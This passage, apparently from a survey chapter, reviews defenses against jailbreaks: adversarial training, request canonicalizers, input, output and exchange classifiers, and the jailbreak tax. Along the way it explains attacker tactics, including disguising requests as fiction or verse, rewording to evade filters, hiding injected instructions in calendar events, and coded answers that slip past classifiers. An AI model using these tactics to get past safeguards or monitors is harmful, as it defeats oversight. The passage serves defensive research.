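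A defender trained only on attacks could get a high reward by refusing everything. DACE prevents this by making half of its starting requests harmless. When the defender refuses a harmless request, it loses reward and the attacker gains reward. The attacker therefore searches for false refusals as well as jailbreaks, and both become training data.

The next table compares models before and after DACE. The attack figures come from the automated attacker that did best against the untrained model. DACE training didn't include this attacker. The last column shows how often the target answered harmless requests written to look like attacks.

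| Target | Attack success, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0% → 42.8% | 99.2% → 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.1% → 22.8% | 100% → 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% → 22.8% | 99.2% → 96.0% |

Llama's drop on the 250 harmless requests means it wrongly refused eight more of them. That is a small drawback compared with cutting attack success by more than half, but it could matter across millions of ordinary users. The attack results come from single training runs on small, fairly old models.

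Attacks spread over a conversation remained a serious problem. DACE's grid describes single messages, and its defender never trained on longer exchanges. Given ten strategies for each of 158 harmful behaviors, a multi-turn attacker succeeded at least once on 94.9 percent of the behaviors before the defender's training and 79.1 percent afterward. The training gave some protection against multi-turn attacks, but an attacker with several tries would still usually succeed.

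Designing the grid was a bigger obstacle than compute. All the training ran on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the replayed attacks added about 25 percent to the number of responses the models generated per round. But a disguise that fits none of the ten styles earns no variety bonus, so the defender still depends partly on someone having thought of the right categories.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. It used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or emails that the agent reads. TechInformed reported that the attacker found a new class of attacks and that OpenAI released a model trained against them. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

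### Repeated attempts and the risk of a ban

In all these experiments, attackers could use every attempt they had paid for. Someone attacking a company's model may lose the account first. A simple model captures this race. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, leads to a ban with probability $d$, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that success comes first is

$$p+(1-p-d)\,p+(1-p-d)^2p+\dots=\frac{p}{p+d}$$

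Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, as these illustrative values show.

| Success per attempt | Ban per attempt | Chance that success comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 20% |
| 2% | 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 2% | 2% | 50% |

Doubling the success rate helps the attacker exactly as much as halving the risk of a ban. Better writing might do both, since a disguise that gets past the target may also get past the monitor. Moving from the first row to the last raises the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban from one in five to one in two, even though 98 percent of attempts still fail.

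The formula also shows how much modest improvements in the target reduce an attacker's chance of success. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts against o1-preview, and 22.6 when it reasoned for longer, which correspond to success rates of about 9 and 4.4 percent per attempt. With an assumed 4 percent risk of a ban, the longer reasoning would lower the overall chance of success from 69 to 53 percent. Raising the risk of a ban to 8 percent instead would lower it by about as much.

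A banned attacker can open another account. On average, an attacker loses $d/p$ accounts before succeeding, which is four in the first row of the table. If new accounts are free, bans do little more than delay the attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that account-based defenses assume a stable identity. It also notes that identity checks could make new accounts harder to obtain, and that switching between accounts may itself look suspicious.

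A monitor can also look for similar attacks across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), six testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. Comparing sessions helped the monitor catch repeated jailbreak attempts even when a tester switched IDs, because testers reused variants of the same attack. A model that can vary its disguises therefore helps the attacker, since a monitor has more trouble connecting attacks that have little in common.

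The risk of a ban may be much lower than 4 percent in practice. One monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) flagged 12 percent of conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and 15 percent of those that didn't, so bans based on its flags would have hit the wrong conversations at a higher rate. Even if a far better monitor wrongly banned a user in only one of every 10,000 harmless conversations, about 10 percent of people would lose their accounts within 1,000 conversations. Wrongful bans therefore limit how high a defender can push $d$, a constraint that attackers don't share.

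The model assumes that $p$ is the same for every attempt, which is rarely true. Some requests may never succeed, so further attempts at them are wasted. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive attempt did almost as well as a long search against one of the targets. But $p$ may rise with each attempt if the attacker learns from failures.

The attacker's chances can also jump after the first success. Suppose a project needs five forbidden answers from one account, and each is a separate race against a ban that the attacker has a 20 percent chance of winning. The attacker gets all five only 0.03 percent of the time. If the first success reveals a universal jailbreak that then works on half of all attempts, the chance of getting all five rises to about 15 percent, even though each attempt still carries a 4 percent risk of a ban. Most of the attacker's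 risk then comes before the first success, so a monitor that reacts slowly may miss the only stage when a ban would have helped much.

Attackers can avoid some of that risk by developing an attack on a private copy of an open-weight model. They face no ban while they search for one that works, and they need the company's model only to use the result. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that token strings prepared on a small open model worked on 15 percent of requests to a larger one, and that more attempts raised that rate little.

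## Rewriting requests in plain language before judging them

Adversarial training and longer reasoning try to make a model resist a disguised request. A defender can also rewrite the request in plain words before any safeguard judges it. This reduces the number of styles a safeguard has to handle, whereas SafeStyle teaches a model to refuse in more styles.

A paraphraser rewrites a story in plainer words but keeps it a story, while a canonicalizer drops the story and keeps only the request. Given the poem that asks how to bake bread, a paraphraser might write, "I have flour, water, yeast, salt, an oven and a free morning. Tell me what to do and when to let the dough rise." A canonicalizer might write, "The user wants a bread recipe." The two results are close because the poem is short and its purpose is clear. They would differ much more for a request hidden in three pages of fiction.

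A safeguard built around a canonicalizer would handle the poem in five steps.

1. The rewriter reads the whole message, which is four lines of rhymed verse.
2. It extracts the request. The last two lines ask for the steps and the resting time, while the first two only list what the user has.
3. It restates the request as "The user wants a recipe for bread made from flour, water, yeast and salt, including when to let the dough rise."
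4. A judge, which can be a classifier or a general model, reads the restatement and labels it allowed.
5. The target model answers. If the judge had labeled the restatement forbidden, the system would have refused.

The designer still has to decide whether the target model receives the original request or the plain restatement. If it receives the restatement, the disguise is gone, but a user who hoped for a recipe in verse gets an ordinary one. If it receives the original, the reply can suit the poem, but a disguise that got past the judge can also work on the target.

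### Paraphrasing away odd tokens

Paraphrasing requests began as a defense against gibberish added to harmful requests. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested it on harmful requests followed by 20 seemingly random tokens. The attack depends on those exact tokens, which a paraphraser usually leaves out because they mean nothing. The paraphraser was an early version of ChatGPT, and the targets were three small open models.

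| Target | Attack success | Attack success after paraphrasing | Success of plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the adversarial string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with nearly every harmful request even without the string. Alpaca's small improvement came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes declined to reword a harmful request. Rewriting only makes a harmful request easier to recognize, so something else still has to refuse it.

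The defense also made the models' answers to ordinary instructions about 10 to 15 percent worse. Jain and colleagues suspect this was partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it.

Paraphrasing works less well against fluent attacks because they contain no odd tokens for it to remove. In *AutoDAN* (2023), paraphrasing cut the success rate of an odd-token attack from 97 to 6 percent, but that of a fluent attack only from 97 to 68 percent.

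*Breaking the Assumptions* examined a more elaborate defense that rewords each request in several ways, such as summarizing or translating it, and takes a majority vote over the results. It tested the defense on six open models using 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks. The average attack success rate was 16.0 percent with the defense and 13.3 percent without it. The increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the defense helped. The harmful content of these jailbreaks was in their meaning, which the rewording is meant to preserve.

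### Attackers can paraphrase too

Attackers can use the same models to reword their requests. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured how well a fixed filter works against reworded attacks. The filter blocked any message matching one of eight patterns typical of well-known attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each of 60 attack templates, for 300 in total.

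The filter blocked 10 percent of the originals and 2 percent of the paraphrases. Its block rate fell from 20 to 5 percent on jailbreaks, and from 25 percent to zero on attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The latter comparison used only eight original templates, two of which the filter had caught. Limits on how fast a user can send requests showed no such drop, but they blocked none of the originals once the test stayed below the limit.

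This was a small test of a weak defense. The filter missed nine in ten attacks even before they were paraphrased, a single model wrote all the paraphrases, and most of the targets were simple stand-in programs rather than language models. Maiorano checked 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand, so some of the rest may have lost their harmful purpose. The results provide little evidence about safeguards that judge meaning.

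Rewriting requests in a standard form is attractive because an attacker's model can produce new wordings almost without limit, and a filter's author can't list them all. A good canonicalizer, the tool that does this rewriting, would turn five paraphrases of a request into roughly the same sentence. But it would also delete the phrases that the filter looks for, since they are usually part of the disguise. A defender who wants to use both should therefore run the filter on the original message.

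### Rewriters that restate the request

By late 2025, defenders had started using capable language models to remove style as well as gibberish from requests. In *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025), GPT-4.1 rewrote emotionally styled requests in a neutral style, which lowered the attack success rate on all 16 models tested. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell from 63 to 14 percent.

*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) introduces a canonicalizer, in which a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, restates each request in five direct ways. The model is instructed to keep the user's real objective, add nothing new and never make a harmful objective sound milder. Four small open models then rate the original and each restatement from 0 (harmless) to 10, and the system averages the four ratings of each text.

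If any of the six texts averages 6 or more, the system blocks the request. If all six average below 3, the original goes to the target unchanged. In between, the system compares the original's score $S_0$ with the scores $S_1,\dots,S_5$ of the restatements:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}S_i-S_0$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the request looks worse in plain words, which suggests that its original wording was hiding something. The target then receives the highest-scoring restatement. If $\Delta$ is zero or negative, the target receives the original request. A warning is included in both cases.

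In a hypothetical case, a request scores 3.5 and its restatements score 4, 4.5, 5, 5 and 5.5. The restatements average 4.8, so $\Delta$ is 1.3 and the target gets the version that scored 5.5. It gets the most alarming version because a target trained to refuse is more likely to recognize that one. The bread poem and its restatements should all score near zero, so the user could still get an answer in verse.

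The test applied three kinds of disguise to 300 harmful requests. It also included 300 harmless requests that sound sensitive. The targets were a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refuses and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its ordinary safety training.

| | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests stopped, full system | 91.4% | 100% |
| Disguised requests stopped, without rewriting | 50.7% | 64.5% |
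| Harmless requests refused, full system | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, without rewriting | 8.5% | 16.5% |

Rewriting made a very large difference without increasing false refusals. With no defense, the two target models refused about 6 and 10 percent of the harmless requests. An older defense, which analyzes the user's intention once before answering, stopped about 85 and 99 percent of the disguised requests but also refused 46 and 38 percent of the harmless ones.

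The exact figures depend heavily on the setup, so they may not hold elsewhere. On one kind of disguise, adding a fifth rating model raised false refusals from 8 to 32 percent. Using five restatements instead of one lowered them from 24 to 8 percent, which is puzzling, since every extra restatement gives a harmless request another chance to reach the blocking score. The main results use the combination that did best in these comparisons. Each message also needs 24 ratings, which few companies would accept for all their traffic.

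### Attackers who know about the rewriter

The disguises in Wang and colleagues' test came from existing attacks, and nobody adapted them to the canonicalizer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google, describes the best test against informed attackers. The attacker shared a calendar event containing a hidden instruction to leak the user's passport number, and a second model paraphrased the event before Gemini 2.0 read it.

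Google tried three automated attacks on 500 test conversations. It ran the test once with attacks developed against an undefended model and once with attacks developed against the model with the paraphraser in place.

| Kind of attack | No defense | Paraphraser, attack not adapted | Paraphraser, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language, first method | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Natural language, second method | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
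| Odd tokens | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |

The first method recovered nearly all its success after adapting, but the other two did worse after adapting than before. Google suspects that the defense made the search for better attacks harder by giving it unreliable feedback. An attacker who knows about the defense can still use the old attack, so the higher of the success rates before and after adapting is the safer estimate for each attack. By that estimate, the paraphraser protected well against odd tokens, somewhat against one fluent attack and hardly at all against the other.

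*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found something similar when attackers planted text for a search system to retrieve. Paraphrasing the user's query typically reduced the attack's reach by less than 10 percent, and attackers who anticipated the paraphrasing regained all the lost reach.

A canonicalizer should be harder to plan around than a paraphraser. A hidden instruction can survive a paraphrase because it is still an instruction in other words. To beat a canonicalizer, an attacker needs a text whose plain restatement sounds harmless but which still leads the target to give harmful help. The canonicalizer and the target are most likely to interpret a text this differently when the target is the more capable reader, or when the request is ambiguous enough to support two readings. A skilled writer can create that ambiguity deliberately, so creative ability would still help an attacker,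 though perhaps less than it does against a paraphraser. Someone needs to test this by giving attackers full knowledge of a canonicalizer and many attempts.

### What a better rewriter can fix

A rewriter can leave out the request. A weak one might summarize the bread poem as "the user has written a poem about baking," which gives the judge nothing to evaluate. A summary of a long story can omit a single harmful sentence. Jain and colleagues limited the paraphrases in their experiment to 100 tokens, which leaves little room for a complicated request.

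Stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes. Google found no loss of quality when Gemini 1.5 summarized paraphrased emails, but that was an easy test because a summary leaves out most details anyway. Restating a request can also help the model that does it. Bin Safi's models usually refused more often after converting altered spelling back to normal.

Instructions in the text can mislead the rewriter as well as the target. Jain and colleagues showed that someone with full access to a paraphraser could make it reproduce a string of odd tokens exactly, though they expected this to be much harder if the paraphraser's weights were secret.

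The system in *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares passages of the request with passages of the answer as the target model writes it, and keeps the parts that match in meaning. If a poem asks for a recipe and the answer contains one, the matching parts reveal the request without the verse around it. The system then measures how strongly those parts activate the target's own tendency to refuse. Attack success fell to about 5 percent or less on the models highlighted in the paper. Because the system doesn't ask a model to state the user's intention, there is no rewriter to mislead, but it has to let the target start answering.

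*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that models with safety training tend to refuse to rephrase harmful text or to distort it. Distortion by the rewriter is worse, because a judge may approve the distorted version. A defender can at least treat a refusal as a warning, and Google describes refusals as an extra layer of filtering. But if the rewriter is stricter than the target, the system will block requests that the target would have answered properly. A defender could avoid both problems by training a rewriter to describe harmful requests accurately without fulfilling them.

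Fiction and poetry pose a different difficulty, because the form may be what the user wants. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a nurse realizes that someone has poisoned a patient. Rewriting this as "The user wants information about poisoning" would be wrong, because the scene needs no dose or instructions. A better standard form would record the kind of text the user wants and how much usable detail it must contain. The request for a story about a grandmother teaching a child to bake would become "a short story that includes a working bread recipe." A judge could then see that the answer will be a real story and will also work as instructions.

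Even a perfect reader can't always tell genuine context from disguise, because a claim that a request is for research uses the same words whether it is true or false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't always tell them apart. Their harmless test requests also focused on sensitive topics rather than creative writing, so the 8 and 12 percent false refusal rates may not apply to novelists and poets. A stronger rewriter helps with their requests only if the message contains some evidence of what the user intends.

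### Combining a direct check with a rewrite

Rewriting a request can lose information, so a defender may want to judge the original message as well. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as is also true when a classifier is placed in front of a model.

Consider an illustrative system. A direct check of the original catches 60 percent of disguised harmful requests. A rewriter keeps the harmful intent in 90 percent of them, and a judge catches 95 percent of the restatements that keep it. The rewrite route therefore catches

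$$0.90\times 0.95=0.855$$

or 85.5 percent. If the system refuses whenever either check objects, and the errors are independent, a request gets through only when both miss it:

$$1-(1-0.60)(1-0.855)=1-0.4\times 0.145=0.942$$

Out of 1,000 disguised requests, the rewrite route misses 145. The direct check can only add to the total by catching some of those.

| Share of the rewrite route's misses that the direct check catches | Total caught |
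|---|---|
| 60% (independent errors) | 94.2% |
| 30% | about 90% |
| None | 85.5% |

Two safeguards are likely to share some mistakes, because a subtle disguise is hard for any reader to detect. A phrase filter and a canonicalizer may share fewer than two language models would, because the filter checks the disguised wording while the canonicalizer extracts the underlying request.

If the rewriter kept the intent in 98 percent of requests instead of 90 percent, the rewrite route would catch 93.1 percent. The two checks together would then miss 28 requests in 1,000 instead of 58, assuming their errors are independent. Most of the remaining misses on the rewrite route would come from the judge, so further improvements in rewriting would help little.

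False refusals also add up. If the direct check wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless requests and the rewrite route 3 percent, the combination blocks between 3 and 5 percent. Jain and colleagues suggested rewriting only messages that another detector has flagged, which would leave most users unaffected. But in the example, the system could then catch at most the 60 percent that the direct check flags. To catch more, the defender would have to make the first check flag many more messages and rely on the rewrite to clear the harmless ones.

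A 94.2 percent catch rate does not stop a persistent attacker either. If each disguise has a 5.8 percent chance of passing both checks, an attacker who tries 25 unrelated disguises has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one through. The checks alone mostly delay such an attacker, though the target may still refuse the request that passes, and the failed attempts may expose the account.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested layered checks against 1,440 jailbreaks, which a model tried to reword so that they no longer resembled known attacks. The first check compares inputs with a database of those attacks, and 16.1 percent of the jailbreaks got past it. A second check, in which a language model examines the input, let through 3.3 percent of the original total, and 1.4 percent succeeded against the target, a small model called ChatGLM3-6B.

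The original jailbreaks had succeeded 4.9 percent of the time, so rewording them to avoid the first check made them less effective overall. The rewording probably removed part of what made some of them work. But these attackers adapted only to the database, and a more capable attacker would look for wording that gets past every layer at once.

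## Checking the answer as well as the request

A canonicalizer has to work out what a disguised request means. Defenders can avoid part of that problem by checking the answer, because a disguise only helps an attacker if the target produces something usable.

The request is also a poor guide to whether the answer will be harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier for answers, gives the example of a request for arson techniques. The model can answer safely by refusing or by explaining how investigators study fires. But an innocent question can get a dangerous answer if the model volunteers too much. HaloGuard's developers therefore label each answer by its content, regardless of how the request is labeled.

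In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often the label of a request differs from the label of its answer. They gave about 6,000 requests to seven open models and collected 41,944 pairs of request and answer. The labels matched in only 50.46 percent of pairs. Random labels with the same frequencies would have matched about 47 percent of the time, since 53 percent of the requests counted as malicious but only 3.66 percent of the answers were harmful.

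That result exaggerates the gap somewhat. More than four fifths of the "malicious" requests were attempts to override a model's instructions, and many of those don't ask for anything dangerous. But whether an answer was harmful depended on the model as well as the request. Of the 509 requests that got a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 got one from all seven.

Checking the answer also reduced false refusals. Mishra and colleagues trained several classifiers on their data and tested them on 6,998 new pairs, of which about 249 were harmful. Given only the requests, one small classifier caught about 152 of the harmful pairs and wrongly blocked about 175 harmless ones. Given the answers too, it caught about 188 and wrongly blocked about 104. The comparison slightly favors checking both, because the classifier had been trained with the answers present. With only the first 30 percent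 of an answer, the classifiers achieved 85 to 95 percent of their detection score for the full answer.

A safeguard that reads only requests also tends to miss the same harmful requests that the target model fails to refuse. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Four text classifiers also flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. Of the indirect requests that the model answered, the best classifier caught 55 percent and the worst caught 4 percent.

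Harm was easier to detect in the answers than in the requests. For 86 percent of the requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording, two graders both found at least one harmful answer. Their task was easier than a safeguard's would be, because they compared each answer with the original request instead of the softened version that had produced it. Still, the main advantage of checking the answer is that its instructions are just as explicit when the request is indirect.

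### When an answer makes no sense by itself

"Twice as much of the second one, then leave it for an hour" could be advice about bread or about something dangerous. Only a reader who has seen the question can tell which. Attackers can exploit this by getting the target model to answer in a form that looks harmless out of context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that answers in coded or metaphorical language could get past a classifier that read only the answer.

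The defenders' premise therefore needs qualifying, because an answer that is usable to the attacker, who knows the question, needn't be recognizable to a safeguard that sees only the answer. If the safeguard reads the request and the answer together, the attacker has to find a text that the target understands but the safeguard misunderstands, even though both have the same information. That is still possible, but much harder than getting past a safeguard that sees only the answer.

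Anthropic reached this design in two stages, and its first system shows both how well separate checks can work and where they fail.

### Written rules turned into training examples

Anthropic calls the system Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules that define what it should block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it.

1. The developers write a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
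2. A model without refusal training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Other steps vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers filter out accidental refusals and add a large set of ordinary harmless requests.
5. They train one model on the results as an input classifier and another as an output classifier.

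The rules about harmless content, such as school chemistry and household cleaning products, matter as much as the others. Without them, a classifier could get most of its training examples right by treating all chemistry as harmful.

The method depends on the creative ability of the defender's model, which has to write both the disguises and the answers. When the threat changes, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for attackers to supply them.

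The output classifier works while the target is still writing. After each token it produces a score $z$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ converts to a probability that the full answer will be harmful. By the end of training, the prediction at token $T$ is the highest probability so far:

$$p_T=\max_{\tau\le T}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

Taking the maximum score matches how the system is used, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer. An answer might still reveal something before the classifier stops it. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, this happened in 1.17 percent of attempts.

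### How well the first system worked

About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from the first prototype, for rewards of up to \$15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it quite impractical.

An improved version kept most of the protection with much smaller drawbacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a test of 10,000 model-written jailbreaks, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

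Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each part of the defense contributed, using a sample of the testers' attacks on the prototype. With only Claude's refusal training, 14 percent of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier lowered that to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5 percent. The output classifier therefore stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the other two defenses. The initial 14 percent was low because many testers had reworded the questions until little of the harmful meaning was left.

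The best evidence for checking answers is that output classifiers did better on disguises they hadn't seen in training than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new disguise changes the request much more than the answer, so the answers still looked like the training examples. They also suspect that some of the new jailbreaks made the target model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

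In February 2025, Anthropic put the improved system online and invited the public to break it. It held for five days. By the end of the seventh, four participants had got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Participants had some help that real attackers would lack. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

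### Reading the request and the answer together

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in January 2026. Its main change is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request as the target model generates it. Cunningham and colleagues compared this classifier with separate input and output classifiers by counting high-risk flaws. They defined these as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many high-risk flaws per attempt but needed 50 percent more compute.

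A two-stage cascade reduced the compute needed. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more compute. Because the first classifier refers exchanges rather than refusing them, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

The first stage of the final system is a probe that reads the target's internal activations, which are numbers the target already computes as it processes the conversation, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the probe's scores over neighboring tokens, so one alarming word isn't enough to trigger the probe.

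The probe refers about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which combines both scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a hypothetical case, the probe gives a score of 2, which suggests harm, while the classifier gives −3. The combined score is −0.25, which corresponds to a 44 percent probability of harm, so a system with a threshold of 50 percent would let the conversation continue.

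| System | Added compute, relative to the first row | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total overhead of about 1 percent for the final system. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak.

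The savings in compute are clear, but the gains in robustness are less certain because few flaws were found. The four rows of the table are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade in the third row, though only with much effort and automated tools.

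Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier made more independent errors than two classifiers did, and performed better as a pair. Karne found almost no benefit from combining monitors, including probes, when the total rate of false alarms stayed at 1 percent. Indirect wording made the target's internal state look less alarming, so the probes missed the same requests as the other monitors. One likely reason for the difference is that Karne's monitors saw only requests, while Cunningham's could also react to what the target wrote in response.

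### What the refusal rates mean for users

A refusal rate of 0.38 percent would block 38,000 of every 10 million harmless messages. A rate of 0.05 percent would block 5,000, and the prototype's 44 percent would have blocked 4.4 million.

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The first is the rise in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, which comes to 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The second is the share of real traffic that the new system flagged during a month of running in the background. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design refused 0.073 percent of messages, and by that measure the drop is about a third.

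Even a false refusal rate of 0.05 percent produces many more false refusals than stopped attacks if attacks are rare. Suppose that one message in 100,000 is an attack and that the system stops 95 percent of attacks. Out of 10 million messages, 100 would be attacks. The system would stop 95 of them and block about 5,000 harmless messages, more than 50 for every attack stopped.

Sharma and colleagues saw those refusals increase more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. A refusal rate that most users would never notice can be a daily nuisance for a chemist, or for anyone else whose normal work resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect.

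### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who gets past every check may still be disappointed with the answer. A complicated disguise gives the target more to keep track of, and the answer can suffer. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If a model scores $a_0$ on a test normally and $a_j$ under a jailbreak, the tax is

$$d=\frac{a_0-a_j}{a_0}$$

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers much worse. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent, and another cut it to 49 percent. Defenders might hope that attackers will need increasingly elaborate disguises and get increasingly poor answers as a result.

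In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested that hope in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured performance on five benchmarks, mostly about biology. To avoid underestimating an attacker, they tried ten ways of prompting for each combination and kept the best score. The average jailbreak tax was 33.1 percent for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7 percent for Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning.

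Stronger models lose less performance mainly because they can follow a convoluted request and still have enough ability left to answer the question. Across all the models, performance fell 21.8 percent on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that relied most on memory. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out on its own, even a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent. The loss may therefore remain substantial for complex work.

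A smaller tax makes each successful jailbreak more useful, especially for a project with many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of such a project, in which every step must succeed and someone with an unrestricted AI has a 95 percent chance of completing each one. The following table applies Zhu and colleagues' two averages to a ten-step project. It is only an illustration, because a lower test score may not reduce the chance of completing a real step by the same proportion.

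| Jailbreak tax | Chance that one step works | Chance that all ten work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 7.7% | 88% | 27% |
| 33.1% | 64% | 1% |

Someone who jailbreaks the stronger model is about 25 times as likely to finish the project. Jailbreaks of that model would have to succeed about 1/25 as often to keep the expected number of finished projects the same. The stronger model probably also has more knowledge, which the table doesn't include. Risk can therefore rise even as the attack success rate falls.

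Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) to argue that a model is safe to release. In their tests, one automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful requests and reduced the strongest model's accuracy by only about 2 percent. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study don't get past current classifiers, so their low tax matters less for now. The study used harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones and covered only one company's models.

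The study provides less evidence about creative disguises, because 19 of its 28 jailbreaks used codes or ciphers. The rest, which included role play, reduced performance by less than 10 percent for every model except the weakest. That makes sense, since a story is much easier to follow than a cipher. An attacker who can disguise a request in good prose probably gets answers nearly as good as the model would normally give.

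### What better writing does to each check

Better writing can help harmful requests get past a classifier that reads requests, but it can also help train that classifier. Karne trained one on harmful requests in all three wordings, from blunt to indirect, and its catch rate on indirect requests that the target would answer rose from 24 to 98 percent. But the classifier also learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16 percent of harmless requests written that way. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data, false alarms fell to 1.1 percent and the catch rate was still 89 percent. The defender therefore needs a model that can write harmless and harmful text in the same style, and models that write better should be able to do this.

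When Karne added 1,350 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests to the training data, the share of harmful requests the classifier caught fell to 4 percent in one version of the training. Most of the added requests were worded indirectly, so the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. Training a classifier on thousands of innocent stories and no harmful ones might similarly teach it to treat fiction as safe.

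When a classifier reads answers, the target model's writing ability matters more than the attacker's. A target that writes well can put an answer into a metaphor or a scene that is clear to the person who asked but looks innocent to anyone else. As the jailbreak tax shrinks, jailbroken answers also become less clumsy. If clumsiness helped the output classifiers recognize unfamiliar jailbreaks, as Sharma and colleagues suspect, fluent answers will be harder to catch.

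An exchange classifier has to interpret the disguise, which is difficult if the classifier is much smaller than the model that wrote it. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust. The probe offers a way to keep up with less compute because it uses the target's own internal representation of the conversation, which gives it better information as the target gets better at interpreting stories. Developers would still have to retrain the probe for each new model, and Karne's results show that a target can interpret a request well enough to answer it while its internal signal of harm stays weak.

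### The cost to writers of fiction

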